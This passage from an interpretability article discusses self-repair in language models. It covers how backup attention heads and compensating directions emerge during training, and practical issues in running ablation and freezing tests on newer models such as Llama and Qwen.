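The five families are Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. The pattern was absent in GPT-2 and Phi, so it can't explain the results for the name movers. It suggests that newer models may have a source of self-repair that GPT-2 small lacks. But the cancellation was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, and it concerns the whole vector that a layer adds, not only the part that affects a particular answer.

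Patrawala and colleagues also followed the pattern through training. In OLMo 7B, it was missing after 5% of training, visible in the middle layers after 21%, and stronger and more widespread later. Two other OLMo models developed it the same way. Pretraining may produce the compensating directions in the true-or-false task too, since Ahmad and colleagues saw the same response in the versions of their models without instruction tuning.

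Neither study follows backup heads through training. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training updates occasionally break a component, which would reward the model for having a replacement even without dropout. Researchers could investigate this by repeating the freezing test on versions of a model saved during training. If backups formed as protection against broken components, their response might appear or grow after the primary heads had learned the task. If the response appeared together with the primary heads, it would more likely be a side effect of how those heads interact with later ones. Neither result would be conclusive, but either would help narrow down the explanations.

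### Running the test on a new model

Before searching for backup heads in another model, it makes sense to check whether heads do much of the repair. Rushing and Nanda divide the total into three parts:

self-repair = change in later heads' direct effects + change in later MLPs' direct effects + remainder due to the final LayerNorm

If the heads' share is small, the experimenter should include MLP neurons among the candidates. The split is only a rough guide, because a head can also contribute by changing a later MLP's output.

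Gong and colleagues point out that documented labels for backup heads exist only for name completion in GPT-2 small. Elsewhere, there is no list of known backups to check the results against, so the loss from freezing has to serve as the test, with the same controls as in GPT-2 small.

The model's weights can help shorten the list of candidates. In the four instruction-tuned models, Ahmad and colleagues measured how well the core neurons' outputs matched what each later direction reads. This match had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the size of the direction's response. But the match was about as closely related to the direction's importance in the intact model as to the size of its response, and it doesn't predict whether the direction will compensate or make the loss worse.

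Larger models also have many more heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small. Scoring them by conditional co-ablation was still practical, taking six minutes for 48 prompts on one GPU. At the same speed, testing all of the more than half a million pairs of candidates to find backups that compensate for each other would take about 25 hours.

Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share keys and values. Experimenters can still ablate or freeze one head's output, and Gong and colleagues scored each query head separately. But patching shared keys or values changes every head in the group. To find out through which inputs the ablation affects one head, an experimenter should give that head its own copy of the keys and values and patch only the copy.

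The list of components to freeze also has to match the order of computation within the model's layers. In GPT-2 small, the MLP in layer 9 can respond to the loss of head 9.9. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so an MLP can't respond to a head in its own layer. Copying the list from GPT-2 small to Pythia would therefore add components whose freezing has no effect.

Long answers are harder to test than a single name or verdict. Suppose the intact model writes "The recipient is Mary" and the ablated model writes "Mary received it". After the first word, the two runs contain different text, so a head's output copied from one run into the other comes from a different context. The experimenter can avoid this problem by feeding the same answer into both runs and scoring each token, but that hides how the ablation would have changed the model's own choice of words. The experimenter must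 also freeze the head at every position where it could respond, because later tokens can depend on changes at earlier ones. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to text generation.

Larger models are a further gap, since the four studies compared at the start used none with more than nine billion parameters. Garg and Beck (2026) tested Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, but rather than ablating heads in these models, they damaged the prompts by deleting, replacing or misspelling words, or by adding distracting sentences. They describe recovery from such damage as related to self-repair but distinct from it, so it is not by itself evidence of backup heads. They ablated attention heads only in a small model trained on number sequences, where removing up to all eight heads in one layer barely lowered accuracy on average.
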